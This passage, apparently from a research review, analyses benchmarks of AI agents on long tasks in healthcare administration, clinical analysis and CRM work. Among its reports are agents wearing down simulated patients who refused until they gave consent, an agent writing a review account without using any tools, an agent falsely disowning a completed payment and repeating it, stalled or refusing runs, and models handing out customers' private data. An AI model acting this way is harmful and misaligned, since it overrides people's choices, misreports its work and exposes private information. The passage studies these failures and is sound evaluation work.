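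Mittal fitted three curves to the results for each of the 36 combinations of model and task: the geometric curve r^H, a sudden drop at a threshold, and a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 combinations. Most of the exceptions involved strong models that stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task seemed to matter almost as much as the model. Among the three tasks without tool choice, success fell fastest in Cipher, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it, and slowest in Refchain.

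The best of three curves may still fit badly, and the ToolQA results show why this matters. Under r^H, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight. The table compares the squared eight-step rate with the actual 16-step rate for five of the nine models.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |
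| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |

All the success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each, so small differences may be noise. But Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 87% to 13% is too large to be noise, and it is much steeper than r^H predicts. Part of the decline may come from the interface between the model and its tools, because 21% of trajectories across the study contained a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and the share rose as tasks grew longer. ToolQA has no results at 32 steps because the budget ran out.

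Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. However, these averages include steps taken after the first error, which a hazard rate excludes. A wrong string in Cipher usually stays wrong, so if a step counts as correct only when the string is right, accuracy falls even when the risk of a first error is constant. If that risk were 5% per step, the string would be right in 95% of runs after one step and in 44% after 16. The turn accuracy that Sinha and colleagues used does not have this problem.

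Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after an error, but agents on more realistic tasks often do. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks and found that agents repaired 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. Repairing only some of the errors in a task did not seem to help. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. One would expect this if a single unrepaired error often makes a task fail.

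### Is it the steps or the text?

Longer tasks usually have longer texts. To separate the two, Mittal ran Ledger, Refchain and Cipher in three versions with the same operations. In the natural version, the model received one instruction per turn and could see the whole conversation. The compressed version had the same number of turns but showed the model only a short record of the current state and the most recent turns. The padded version gave all the instructions at once.

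Success was highest in the natural version at every length. Each doubling of the task multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 in the natural version, 0.50 in the compressed one and 0.67 in the padded one. One doubling would therefore lower an 80% success rate to 72%, 67% and 73%, respectively. The small difference between the natural and padded versions could easily be due to chance, which suggests that spreading the work over many turns does not cause the decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps is responsible and warns developers against shortening the text to save money.

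However, the compressed version not only shortens the text but also removes earlier work, so its steeper decline may come from the missing information. In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy. The latest turn already contained the total, so the model lost nothing it needed. The two experiments suggest that shortening the text can help or harm depending on what it removes.

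Mittal uses the average reliability per step, 0.61, to estimate success on other benchmarks at 42% for tasks of eight steps and 24% for tasks of 100. But 0.61^8 is only 2%. The higher estimates could come from averaging many curves, some of them nearly flat. If so, they reflect this study's mix of models and artificial tasks, and are weak evidence of how an agent would do on 100 steps of office work. The nine models are also old or small by current standards.

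### Longer chains with newer models

Newer models do better on long chains than r^H predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gives agents the same segments of work both separately and joined into chains, where later segments depend on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate segments. If its errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across the models tested, success fell from about 84% on chains of two segments to 74% on chains of 20, for which the prediction was 41%.

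Part of this advantage comes from the grading. The benchmark checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later segments depend on, so an agent can get some intermediate work wrong and still pass. The rest may be real ability, but the comparison does not show how large each part is. Real tasks could also differ in how much an early mistake matters. A wrong customer address matters if the agent later ships a parcel, but may not matter if it only issues a refund.

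In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents must work out what unfamiliar tools do and use that knowledge in five tasks that depend on one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 completed all five tasks in every run. When the researchers made actions fail at random, these models did just as well, while a Qwen model's completion rate dropped to 35%. Since the best models never failed, the benchmark cannot show how long a chain of tasks would have to be before they failed.

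### Lengthening tasks in four domains

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, counts as eight actions, however many the agent being tested takes. The researchers collected 3,132 trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 2,146 came from operating-system tasks and only 84 from database tasks.

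The researchers lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds necessary steps, such as extra permission checks before changing a file. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one request. For example, in one web task the agent has to report what customers think of a brush and the costs of the latest cancelled and latest pending orders. The set of tasks at each level includes those from the level below, to keep the kind of task and the grading constant. For the web and operating system tasks, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed. This ensures that the starting tasks are possible, but it may make the starting success rate look too high, since the model may have completed some by luck.

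Success rates fell in all four domains, and at some point they dropped sharply. On websites this happened when tasks were only slightly longer, while agents working on operating systems and databases kept moderate success rates for longer. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks grew longer, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%.

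Success can decline under breadth extension even if errors do not spread. An agent that completes each of three independent tasks 90% of the time will complete all three only 73% of the time. The robot results show a much larger decline than this, since it would take about 34 independent tasks at 93% each to bring success down to 7%. But the model had to write the whole plan before the robot moved, so it could not see the results of its actions and repair its mistakes.

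### Seven kinds of failure

To study why runs failed, Wang, Bai and colleagues defined seven categories. The examples below, adapted from theirs, all involve databases.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames a column, but the agent keeps using the old name |
| Instruction | Asked for "churned users", the agent uses its own definition instead of the company's |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records when each entry was created |
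| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Told never to touch the payments data, the agent later proposes a change there |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, which inflates every later result |
| Memory limitation | The agent works from an incomplete list of several hundred tables |

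A language model then assigned the 1,995 failed runs to these categories. On a sample of 40 runs, two human experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.61, and the model agreed with one expert with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The sample is small, and the two experts often differed, so the model's close match with one expert does not make its labels more reliable than the experts' own.

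Planning errors were the largest category in every domain. They accounted for 95% of failures with robot arms, 79% with databases, 75% on websites and 37% on operating systems. On operating systems, misunderstood instructions caused another 26% of failures, the environment 17% and memory limits 15%. The two models also failed differently. Memory limits caused 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, which more often involved the environment or the instructions.

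Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow longer. However, their published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by task length, so planning errors might be just as common among failures on short tasks.

History error accumulation, the category closest to error propagation, made up only 0.1% of failures on operating systems and did not appear elsewhere. Errors may have spread more often than this figure reflects. For their example runs, Wang, Bai and colleagues chose the category that best described where the run first went wrong. If they applied the same rule to the other runs, a bad plan that spoiled 20 later steps would count as a planning error.

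Most of these experiments use artificial tasks with one clear answer, and none lengthens a task from a clinic or a sales office. An insurance request would be harder to lengthen neatly than a running sum. Another document may bring a new rule, and another reviewer may require a submission that the agent cannot take back, so the added step would differ from those before it. The closest equivalents, discussed in later sections, are a test that gives an agent 25 healthcare cases in one session and a study of 396 tasks of different durations.

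## Healthcare benchmarks

χ-Bench, the simulation of healthcare administration mentioned earlier, includes one of the few tests that lengthen an office agent's work. Chen and colleagues tested agents on single cases, then gave them 25 cases in one session, and finally had two agents handle the two sides of the same insurance request.

### Three office jobs

The benchmark covers three jobs in American healthcare, with 25 tasks for each.

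In prior authorisation, the agent works for the hospital or clinic. It finds out what the insurer requires, gathers the documents and submits the request. In one task, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a whole-body scan, and the insurer requires four kinds of document. The pathology report is in the hospital's files, but nobody has attached it to the request. The statement of how the scan would affect treatment is missing altogether. The agent must notice both gaps, attach the report, ask the doctor for the statement and resubmit.

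Utilisation management is the insurer's side of the same process. A nurse compares the request with the insurer's written criteria and passes it to a physician if she cannot approve it. If the insurer intends to refuse, the patient's doctor can argue the case to the insurer's physician in a call known as a peer-to-peer review. The tasks have nine criteria on average, and one has 50.

In care management, a nurse phones a patient with a condition such as heart failure or depression, offers a support programme, assesses the patient's needs and writes a care plan. In the benchmark, a language model plays the patient.

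The agents work with 87 tools that operate 20 simulated apps. They can also consult a 1,290-document handbook of procedures, insurance policies and medical guidelines. People need 21 steps on average to complete a task, and never more than 40.

A run must pass two checks. The final-state check covers the case's status, the letters sent and any changes to other patients' cases. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, then assesses the agent's written reasoning, voting three times on each point. In the insurance tasks, the agent must name the policy section it relied on, so a correct decision with the wrong citation can fail.

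### Results on single cases

Chen and colleagues ran 30 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, and 864 of the 6,750 runs (12.8%) passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, had a pass@1 of 28.0% and a pass^3 of 18.7%. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, had a pass@1 of 20.9% and a pass^3 of 9.3%.

The harness made a large difference to pass rates. Kimi K2.6, an open model, passed 15.6% of runs in the Hermes harness and 3.1% in DeepAgents, which ends a run after a single malformed tool call.

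The scores also depended on which model graded them. When a different model, GLM-5.2, regraded three of the combinations, Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, which cut Opus 4.6's lead from 7.1 percentage points to 0.9. The original judge belongs to the same family as Opus 4.6 and may have favoured it, though GLM-5.2 also lowered the score of a model from its own family, GLM-5.1, from 18.7% to 16.4%. A healthcare worker who checked nine of Opus 4.6's runs agreed with the original judge on 66 of 69 points.

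In the regraded runs, Opus 4.6 passed 15% of the tasks all three times, failed 69% all three times and had mixed results on the other 16%. Most of its shortfall is therefore due to weakness rather than inconsistency. All 30 combinations failed the same 17 of the 75 tasks in every run. These tasks account for 1,530 failures, about a quarter of the total. They may require something that all the agents lacked, or they may be graded incorrectly.

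In prior authorisation, agents passed 37.8% of runs when they had to put together and submit a complete request. They passed 1.6% when the insurer had returned the request for missing documents, and 2.2% when they first had to get more evidence from the doctor. The number of required documents had little effect. Agents passed 15.6% of runs on tasks that required none and 12.2% on tasks that required four or more. In utilisation management, the success rate fell from 28.1% with up to five criteria to 5.9% with ten or more. The longer policies also cover more complicated surgery, which may explain part of the drop.

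### What 28% implies about each step

Chen and colleagues' company, actAVA.ai, reported runs of 60 to 80 steps in the press release announcing the benchmark, *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows* (2026). If a run takes 76 steps, errors are independent and any error makes the run fail, a success rate of 28% implies that the agent gets 98.3% of its steps right (0.28^(1/76)). This suggests that the agent is competent at individual steps but fails because the runs are long.

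This per-step figure depends on what counts as a step, so it is not a measurement. With the 21 steps that people need, the same 28% completion rate implies 94.1% accuracy per step. If the agent immediately repairs half of its errors, it could get 96.7% of its 76 steps right and still complete 28% of tasks.

The calculation also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If they were, Opus 4.6 would have passed about 2% of them three times in a row, but it passed 18.7%.

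### Twenty-five cases in one session

In the long-session test, the agent received all 25 cases of one job and could work on them in any order. Chen and colleagues tested two combinations, with three sessions for each job.

| Job | GPT-5.5, single case | GPT-5.5, 25 cases | Opus 4.7, single case | Opus 4.7, 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 29.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilisation management | 32.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
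| Care management | 1.3% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 2.7% |

Average success fell from 22.7% to 3.8% when agents worked on 25 cases together. The test graded each case separately, so a mistake in one did not automatically fail the others. If the agents had handled the cases as unrelated jobs, the average would have stayed about the same, so the fall must come from working on them together.

The agents left most of the cases unfinished. In utilisation management and care management, they reached a decision or a care plan in only three to eight of the 25 cases. They opened many cases at once (a median of 21 in the runs that Chen and colleagues inspected), saved partial work and moved on. They also did little work on each case, making 243 to 507 tool calls per session, or about 10 to 20 per case, compared with 60 to 80 steps in a single-case run.

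Running out of room for text does not explain the result. GPT-5.5 filled its context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, and had to summarise earlier work about five times in each prior authorisation session. Opus 4.7 has a much larger window and never had to summarise, but it did no better on those cases. The agents may have managed the queue badly or stopped too early, and either could happen without errors spreading between cases.

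The prior authorisation scores are also doubtful. According to the paper's text, neither agent submitted any requests in these sessions, but its table gives both a success rate of 8.0%, or two cases in 25. An agent could pass five of the cases without submitting a request, because it should seek more evidence first. However, the agents would have had to pass an average of two of those five, and in single-case runs all the agents together passed only 2.2% of attempts at such cases. Chen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. If the correct figure is zero, the overall average is 1.1% rather than 3.8%.

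### An agent on each side

Chen and colleagues also had one copy of GPT-5.5 prepare prior authorisation requests for the hospital while another reviewed them for the insurer. On the 23 tasks that suited this arrangement, the pass rate fell from 30.4% when the hospital's agent worked alone to zero when both agents took part.

A run now had to satisfy every check on both sides, which would lower the score even if neither agent affected the other. GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of the separate utilisation management tasks. If that rate applied here and the two results were independent, both agents would succeed in about 9.7% of runs. The chance of no successes in 23 runs would then be roughly one in ten, so the fall to zero is only weak evidence that one agent's errors caused the other to fail.

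The recorded failures suggest that many cases stalled. The agents did not submit the request in two cases, did not finish the insurer's physician review in 18, and failed the final judgement in five. These counts add up to 25, so the categories may overlap. Five tasks required a peer-to-peer call, and neither agent asked for one in any of them.

### Why the runs failed

Chen and colleagues assigned each of the 5,886 failed runs to one category.

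| Category | Share of failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent had the relevant facts but made the wrong medical or procedural judgement |
| Workflow completion | 23.3% | The agent left out a required step |
| Abstained or stuck | 15.6% | The agent ran out of time, went in circles or refused to act |
| Policy compliance | 13.2% | The agent misread the wording of a rule |
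| Tool use | 10.7% | The agent chose the wrong tool or wrote an invalid call |
| Harness fault | 1.0% | The surrounding software crashed |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | The agent recorded something that contradicted its information or had no basis in it |

The categories describe what went wrong but not when, so they cannot show how many failures came from error propagation. A wrong clinical judgement may have been the agent's only mistake, made at the last step, or it may have resulted from overlooking a document at the start. Chen and colleagues found that in the clinical reasoning failures, the agents had opened 44% of the policies cited in the correct solution, compared with only 18.5% in the policy failures.

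Many failures can clearly be explained without error propagation. A third of all failed runs (1,970) ended before the judge could give a verdict. In one task, an agent preparing a request for shoulder surgery had all the necessary information but saved the form without any answers. The software listed 16 missing fields and marked the request as not ready. The agent then recommended filling in the missing fields as a next step and stopped.

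Other runs went wrong early without creating a false record. An agent using Kimi K2.6 omitted the prefix from a tool's name and received an error message that listed the correct names. It overlooked the list and spent the rest of the run trying to write its own software to reach the tools.

In the press release, lead author Haolin Chen gives an example of true propagation, in which one wrong entry for where a treatment will take place "cascades into multiple failures". Neither the press release nor the paper includes a count of how often this happens.

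The hallucination share depends on a strict definition. Opus 4.7 wrote summaries of the failed runs, and a program sorted many of them by keywords. Only suspected hallucinations received a second check, which confirmed 48 and moved 88 to clinical reasoning. Counting all 136 would raise the share from 0.8% to 2.3%. Even 2.3% may be too low, because the paper reports no hallucinations for utilisation management but describes a run of that job in which Grok 4.3 wrote an account of the whole review without calling a single tool.

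### Pressing patients for consent

Care management has the clearest case of an early fault that spoils later work. The agent must get a patient's agreement to join the programme before assessing them. In 337 failed runs (5.7% of all failures), the agent got this agreement by wearing down a patient who had refused.

Arun Desai, a simulated patient with kidney failure and diabetes, told the agent that he was doing fine with his routine and that every programme adds paperwork. The agent kept changing its offer and asking again until he gave in, then recorded his consent and went on to assess his social circumstances. That consent was invalid, and so was every later step that relied on it, however carefully the agent carried it out.

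The benchmark's handbook conflicts with its grader. The handbook tells nurses to clarify a few facts, treat the first clear refusal as final, close the case and leave information in case the patient reconsiders. But in 15 of the 25 care management tasks, the simulated patient begins by refusing, and the grader fails any agent that closes the case. To pass, the agent must persuade the patient without pressuring them. For one patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, the agent must do five things, such as making sure she can talk privately, and avoid seven others, such as naming her diagnosis without permission.

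Opus 4.6 enrolled a heart patient who had firmly refused. It did so by respecting her independence and being open about what the programme could not do. But an agent that follows the handbook will fail most tasks with unwilling patients, so some of the recorded failures may be correct behaviour. This conflict between the handbook and the tasks does not explain all of the low scores in care management, because agents passed only 11.5% of runs with patients who were willing from the start.

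### How much weight the scores can bear

The benchmark has only 75 tasks, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. For example, GLM-5.1 scored 18.7% in OpenAI's Agents SDK, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 27%.

The human comparison is even smaller. One healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark attempted 15 of the tasks and passed 13. This shows that many of the tasks can be done and suggests a large gap between people and agents, but one person's results cannot establish a typical human score.

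The benchmark comes from ActAVA.ai, which sells a platform for building and deploying healthcare agents and may therefore benefit if general-purpose agents appear inadequate. The company has published the simulator, the tasks and the records of the runs, so others can check its results.

The models in the main χ-Bench results are no longer the latest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, reports gains in computer use and long office tasks over Opus 4.8, which is newer than any Claude model in those results. backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports a new best result with Opus 4.8 but gives no score. The current best is therefore higher than the 28.0% from spring 2026.

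### The same kind of work through a screen

The agents in χ-Bench call tools directly, but many hospital systems can be used only through a screen interface. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that look at screenshots, click and type. Its 135 tasks take place in four simulated websites: a patient record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. The tasks cover prior authorisation, appeals against refused claims, and orders for medical equipment such as wheelchairs.

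Bedi and colleagues divided the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, an average of 12.6 per task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every subtask in it. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use software, completed 36.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's software passed the most subtasks, 82.8%, but completed only 26.7% of the tasks.

This gap looks like small errors compounding, but it is smaller than the r^H formula predicts. If each of 12.6 subtasks had an independent 82.8% chance of success, GPT-5.4 would complete about 9% of the tasks. It completed almost three times as many because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It passed 96.1% of the subtasks that involved finding information but only 66.2% of those that involved the final action, such as submitting a form.

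Bedi and colleagues read Opus 4.6's runs and identified three common problems, though they did not count how often each occurred. The agent often discovered late in a task that it needed something from the patient's record, and seldom went back for it. It avoided downloading and uploading files. It also forgot details, because it could see only its most recent steps and often failed to write important information in the notes it was allowed to keep. This last problem is close to error propagation, because an omission early in the run makes a later step fail.

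Changing the setup had a larger effect than changing the model. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists Opus 4.6 at 14.8% with Bedi and colleagues' standard harness and 36.3% with Anthropic's software. In the standard harness, Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% when it received a structured list of the buttons and fields on each page instead of a screenshot. Agents in that harness completed more than 90% of tasks when the instructions spelled out the steps. The tasks were just as long, so length alone cannot explain the low scores, and much of the difficulty lay in working out what each task required.

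Training can supply some of that knowledge. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model, on successful runs from 100 of the tasks. It then completed 40% of the other 35, up from 17% before training. It beat Opus 4.6 by about 14 percentage points, but with so few test tasks, that is a lead of about five tasks.

As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 shared the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard, 51.9%. Anthropic ran these tests itself on its own version of the benchmark, gave the agents written guides to each portal, and used Opus 4.8 to grade the free-text answers. It warns against comparing these scores directly with the original results. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2% in the same setup, a gap of nine tasks. Anthropic ran each task only once, so the gap could be partly chance.

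### From records to treatment decisions

Earlier healthcare tests focused on clinical work. *MedAgentBench*, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives agents access to a simulated patient record system and asks them to do tasks such as ordering laboratory tests. The agent works in one system and doesn't have to deal with an insurer or search a large body of rules. Chen and colleagues class its tasks as short.

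*PhysicianBench*, by Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, describes a more demanding test, also from Stanford and with some of the same researchers. Its 100 tasks combine looking up records, deciding on treatment, placing orders and writing a plan. In one, a patient whose body makes too little cortisol reports worsening tiredness. The agent must judge whether the hormone dose is too low, propose a new one, refer the patient to a heart specialist and say what to do if the change does not help.

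GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 46.3% and a pass^3 of 28.0%, while Opus 4.6 had a pass@1 of 31.7%. This reverses their order on χ-Bench, so a ranking in one kind of healthcare work does not necessarily carry over to another. Agents that took more steps did not do worse. GPT-5.5 averaged 42 tool calls per task and completed 46.3% of tasks, while Opus 4.7 averaged 16 calls and completed 29.3%. An agent may use extra calls to check its work, which would lower its risk of failure.

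Clinical reasoning accounts for about 52% of the failed checkpoints in PhysicianBench, and Liu and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. That share depends partly on how many checkpoints test clinical reasoning. In the cortisol task, three of the six do, so an agent equally weak at everything would have half its failures in clinical reasoning. If the other tasks are similar, the 52% figure is weak evidence that agents find clinical reasoning especially hard.

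### Following an error through a data analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) examined each stage of an agent's work separately, so errors can be traced from where they began to how far they spread. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, analysed records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. A published study of the same data provided the correct results. Keane tested three versions of the Claude app (Chat, Code and Cowork) with three levels of instruction, and ran each combination three times, for 27 runs.

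At the middle level of instruction, the agent received the aims of the study, wrote its own plan and carried it out. All six runs in Chat and Code selected 5,794 eyes for the first analysis instead of 5,978. The agent had written the inclusion condition as "more than" a limit when it should have been "at least", so it dropped the 184 eyes exactly at the limit.

This error affected everything the agent calculated from that group, but it barely changed the result. The estimated median time for patients to reach good vision was about two years in every completed run, whether or not the analysis included the missing eyes.

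The agent made the same mistake in all six runs, so repeating the work would not have revealed it. A vote among the runs would have unanimously chosen the wrong number. Voting helped MAKER complete a million-step puzzle, but it relies on mistakes differing between attempts.

More detailed instructions fixed this error but not others. When Keane gave the agent a full plan, seven of the eight completed runs selected the right number of eyes. The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the main statistical model and explained why, but the agent included it anyway. In four of the eight runs, this or another coding error lowered the estimated effect of a patient's initial eyesight by 12% to 15%.

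In one of those runs, an error led to a false medical conclusion. The agent wrote its code in Python rather than the R language of the original study and split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The program ran without an error message, but its result pointed in the wrong direction. The agent copied the result accurately into its summary, then wrote that patients with better initial eyesight kept good vision for a shorter time. It called the finding paradoxical but did not go back to check the code.

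Of the 17 written reports, two contained errors that could mislead a doctor, and only this one's error came from the code. In the other, the agent wrongly concluded that one drug was better than another at restoring good vision.

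## Sales and customer-service benchmarks

Companies use customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of orders, complaints, contacts and sales in progress. Much like an agent working in a hospital's records, an agent in a CRM system looks things up, applies written rules and changes entries. Two benchmarks published in autumn 2026 test how well agents do this work, and the leading agents complete more than 80% of the tasks in one but about 30% in the other.

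### Finding answers in customer records

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested only whether agents could find the right answer. It used a working copy of Salesforce's CRM software filled with invented records for two companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. Nine models attempted 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right queue or spotting an invalid combination of products in a price quote. The agents had two search tools and could not change any records, so to pass the support-case task, for example, an agent only had to name the correct queue.

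In the single-turn version, the request contained everything the agent needed. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user gave out the details gradually, and the agent had to ask for what was missing. The drop in success from about 58% to 35% in the paper's summary compares the consumer company's single-turn result with the business company's multi-turn result. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 54.1% to 35.1% at the business company and from 58.3% to 30.0% at the consumer company. Its largest drop was on tasks that follow a set procedure, its best skill, where it fell from 90% to 40% at the consumer company.

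This drop may come from questions the agent never asked rather than from errors that built up during the conversation. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations and found that in nine of them (45%) the agent never obtained all the information it needed. If the agent would also fail in conversation every task it fails in a single turn, the additional failures make up 29% of its multi-turn failures at one company and 40% at the other. Both shares are below 45%, so unasked questions could account for the whole drop, although 20 conversations are a small sample.

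The researchers also asked the models for information that an outside customer should not receive, such as another customer's email address or the company's unpublished pricing rules. With the standard instructions, the models refused at most 2.9% of these requests. When the instructions told them to decline such requests, the refusal rate in single-turn tests rose to 24.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% for gpt-4o-mini, but was only 1.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, while gpt-4o-mini's stayed at 8.5%. The added instruction worked less well in longer conversations, where gpt-4o-mini refused 47.9% of the requests. Huang and colleagues suggest that the conversation draws the model's attention away from the rule.

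All nine models are now at least 18 months old. Salesforce's next benchmark scores agents on their actions instead of their answers, so its higher scores do not show how much agents have improved on these tasks.

### Acting on the records

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen models on 555 tasks in nine kinds of business. The agents could issue refunds, transfer money, book flights and reschedule repairs. Language models played the customers, as in τ-bench, and conversations could last up to 30 turns.

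Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the actions the agent must take, the details it must enter, the order of the steps, the content of its reply, the final records and anything it must not do. An agent succeeds only if it passes every check, a standard Banerjee and colleagues call strict success. Checks cover the reply in 402 tasks and the final records in only 200.

Strict success ranged from 64.3% for GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 83.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight models scored within three points of the top. Banerjee and colleagues then ran the whole test twice more. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over the three rounds and completed 78.2% of tasks in all three (its pass^3). If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^3 would have been about 63%, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. It completed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds,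 but in the third it failed 15 that it had completed in the second and completed 15 that it had failed.

These scores are far higher than the 28% that the best agent achieved on χ-Bench, the healthcare benchmark, but the tasks are much shorter. Only 235 of the 555 tasks list more than one required action, and the models averaged between about two and eight tool calls per task, whereas people need 21 steps for a healthcare case. Under the r^H formula, an agent that completes 84% of four-step tasks would complete 40% of 21-step tasks. Length could therefore explain much of the gap, even if the individual healthcare steps were no harder. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks also tested different models.

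All three authors work at Salesforce, which has a commercial interest in the subject. According to The Business Times' *Salesforce gives outlook that misses estimates, fuelling malaise* (2026), the company is the largest maker of customer management software and is under pressure to grow its AI business, which includes the Agentforce product line.

### Why customer support scored lowest

Customer support was the hardest domain by a wide margin, and all sixteen models did worse there than on the benchmark as a whole. The table gives each domain's average across the models in the first round, with two features of the domain that might help explain it.

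| Domain | Tasks | Tasks that forbid an action | Branches in the harness | Average strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 125 | 34 | 11 | 56.4% |
| Travel | 93 | 24 | 9 | 77.2% |
| Retail | 95 | 8 | 8 | 82.0% |
| IT service | 66 | 13 | 3 | 84.7% |
| Sales | 18 | 0 | 7 | 85.8% |
| Payments | 73 | 24 | 5 | 87.1% |
| Marketing | 21 | 0 | 3 | 87.5% |
| Field service | 23 | 0 | 4 | 88.0% |
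| Onboarding | 41 | 4 | 2 | 90.2% |

Forbidden actions do not explain why agents completed a larger share of tasks in some domains than in others. They appear in a third of the payment tasks, a larger share than in customer support, yet agents completed 87.1% of the payment tasks.

The number of branches in each domain matches the results more closely. All the models ran in the same harness, which divides each domain into specialised branches, such as returns or bookings. At the start of every turn, the model picks a branch and can use only that branch's tools until the customer's next message, so if it picks the wrong one, it can't use the tool it needs. The three domains with the most branches had the three lowest scores, and the domain with the fewest had the highest. IT service, with few branches and a middling score, is the main exception. Nine domains are too few to show that branching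 lowers scores, and a domain may have many branches because its work is more varied, which could itself make it harder. But some of the apparent difference between kinds of business could come from the harness.

Muse Glimmer 30B, an open model that ranked twelfth overall, scored highest in customer support, at 68.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked first overall, scored 63.2%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for customer support.

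### How little 18 tasks can show

GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 18 sales tasks, but one perfect score among the sixteen models tested is unsurprising. The models averaged 85.8% on these tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 85% would complete all 18 about 5% of the time by luck. If all sixteen had that rate and their results were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of them completed every task.

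The small sample also limits what readers can conclude from the scores about weaker models. Each task is worth 5.6 percentage points, so Claude Opus 5 (88.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (83.3%) differ by one task. None of the 18 tasks forbids an action, so they offer little evidence about how an agent behaves when a customer asks for a discount the agent isn't allowed to give.

### A checkout that ran twice

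In one run, an agent said and did everything required but still left a wrong record. A customer asked for a $15.50 PayPal checkout, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take the payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction, in that order. It did all four on its first turn and correctly told the customer that the purchase had earned 155 points.

The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not returned. The agent responded by claiming that it had made up its earlier result, although the records showed a completed payment. A few messages later it ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and added another 155 points, for a balance of 310.

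The agent took all the required actions in the right order and with the right details, and its reply gave the right number of points. Only the check on the final records failed, because the balance was not the expected 155. The agent's mistake was to deny that it had already completed the work. After that, running the checkout again was reasonable, and the agent did it correctly. The customer had only asked for more detail, but that request triggered the mistake, which then spread through the conversation.

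The grading worked here because the task happened to include the loyalty balance. In the 355 tasks that do not check the final records, a repeated action could go unnoticed unless another check forbade it. The language model that judged the replies also wrongly reported no contradiction in the conversation, even though the agent had announced the purchase and then denied it.

In another run, the error began with the simulated customer. The task was to look up an order's status, which required no password. Grok 4.6 asked for a PIN anyway, and the simulated customer invented one. The agent tried it 18 times, and the system rejected it every time. Meanwhile, the agent also looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it never told the customer. The run ended at a ten-minute limit. Banerjee and colleagues recorded this run under an earlier set of rules, and it does not count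 towards the sixteen models' scores.

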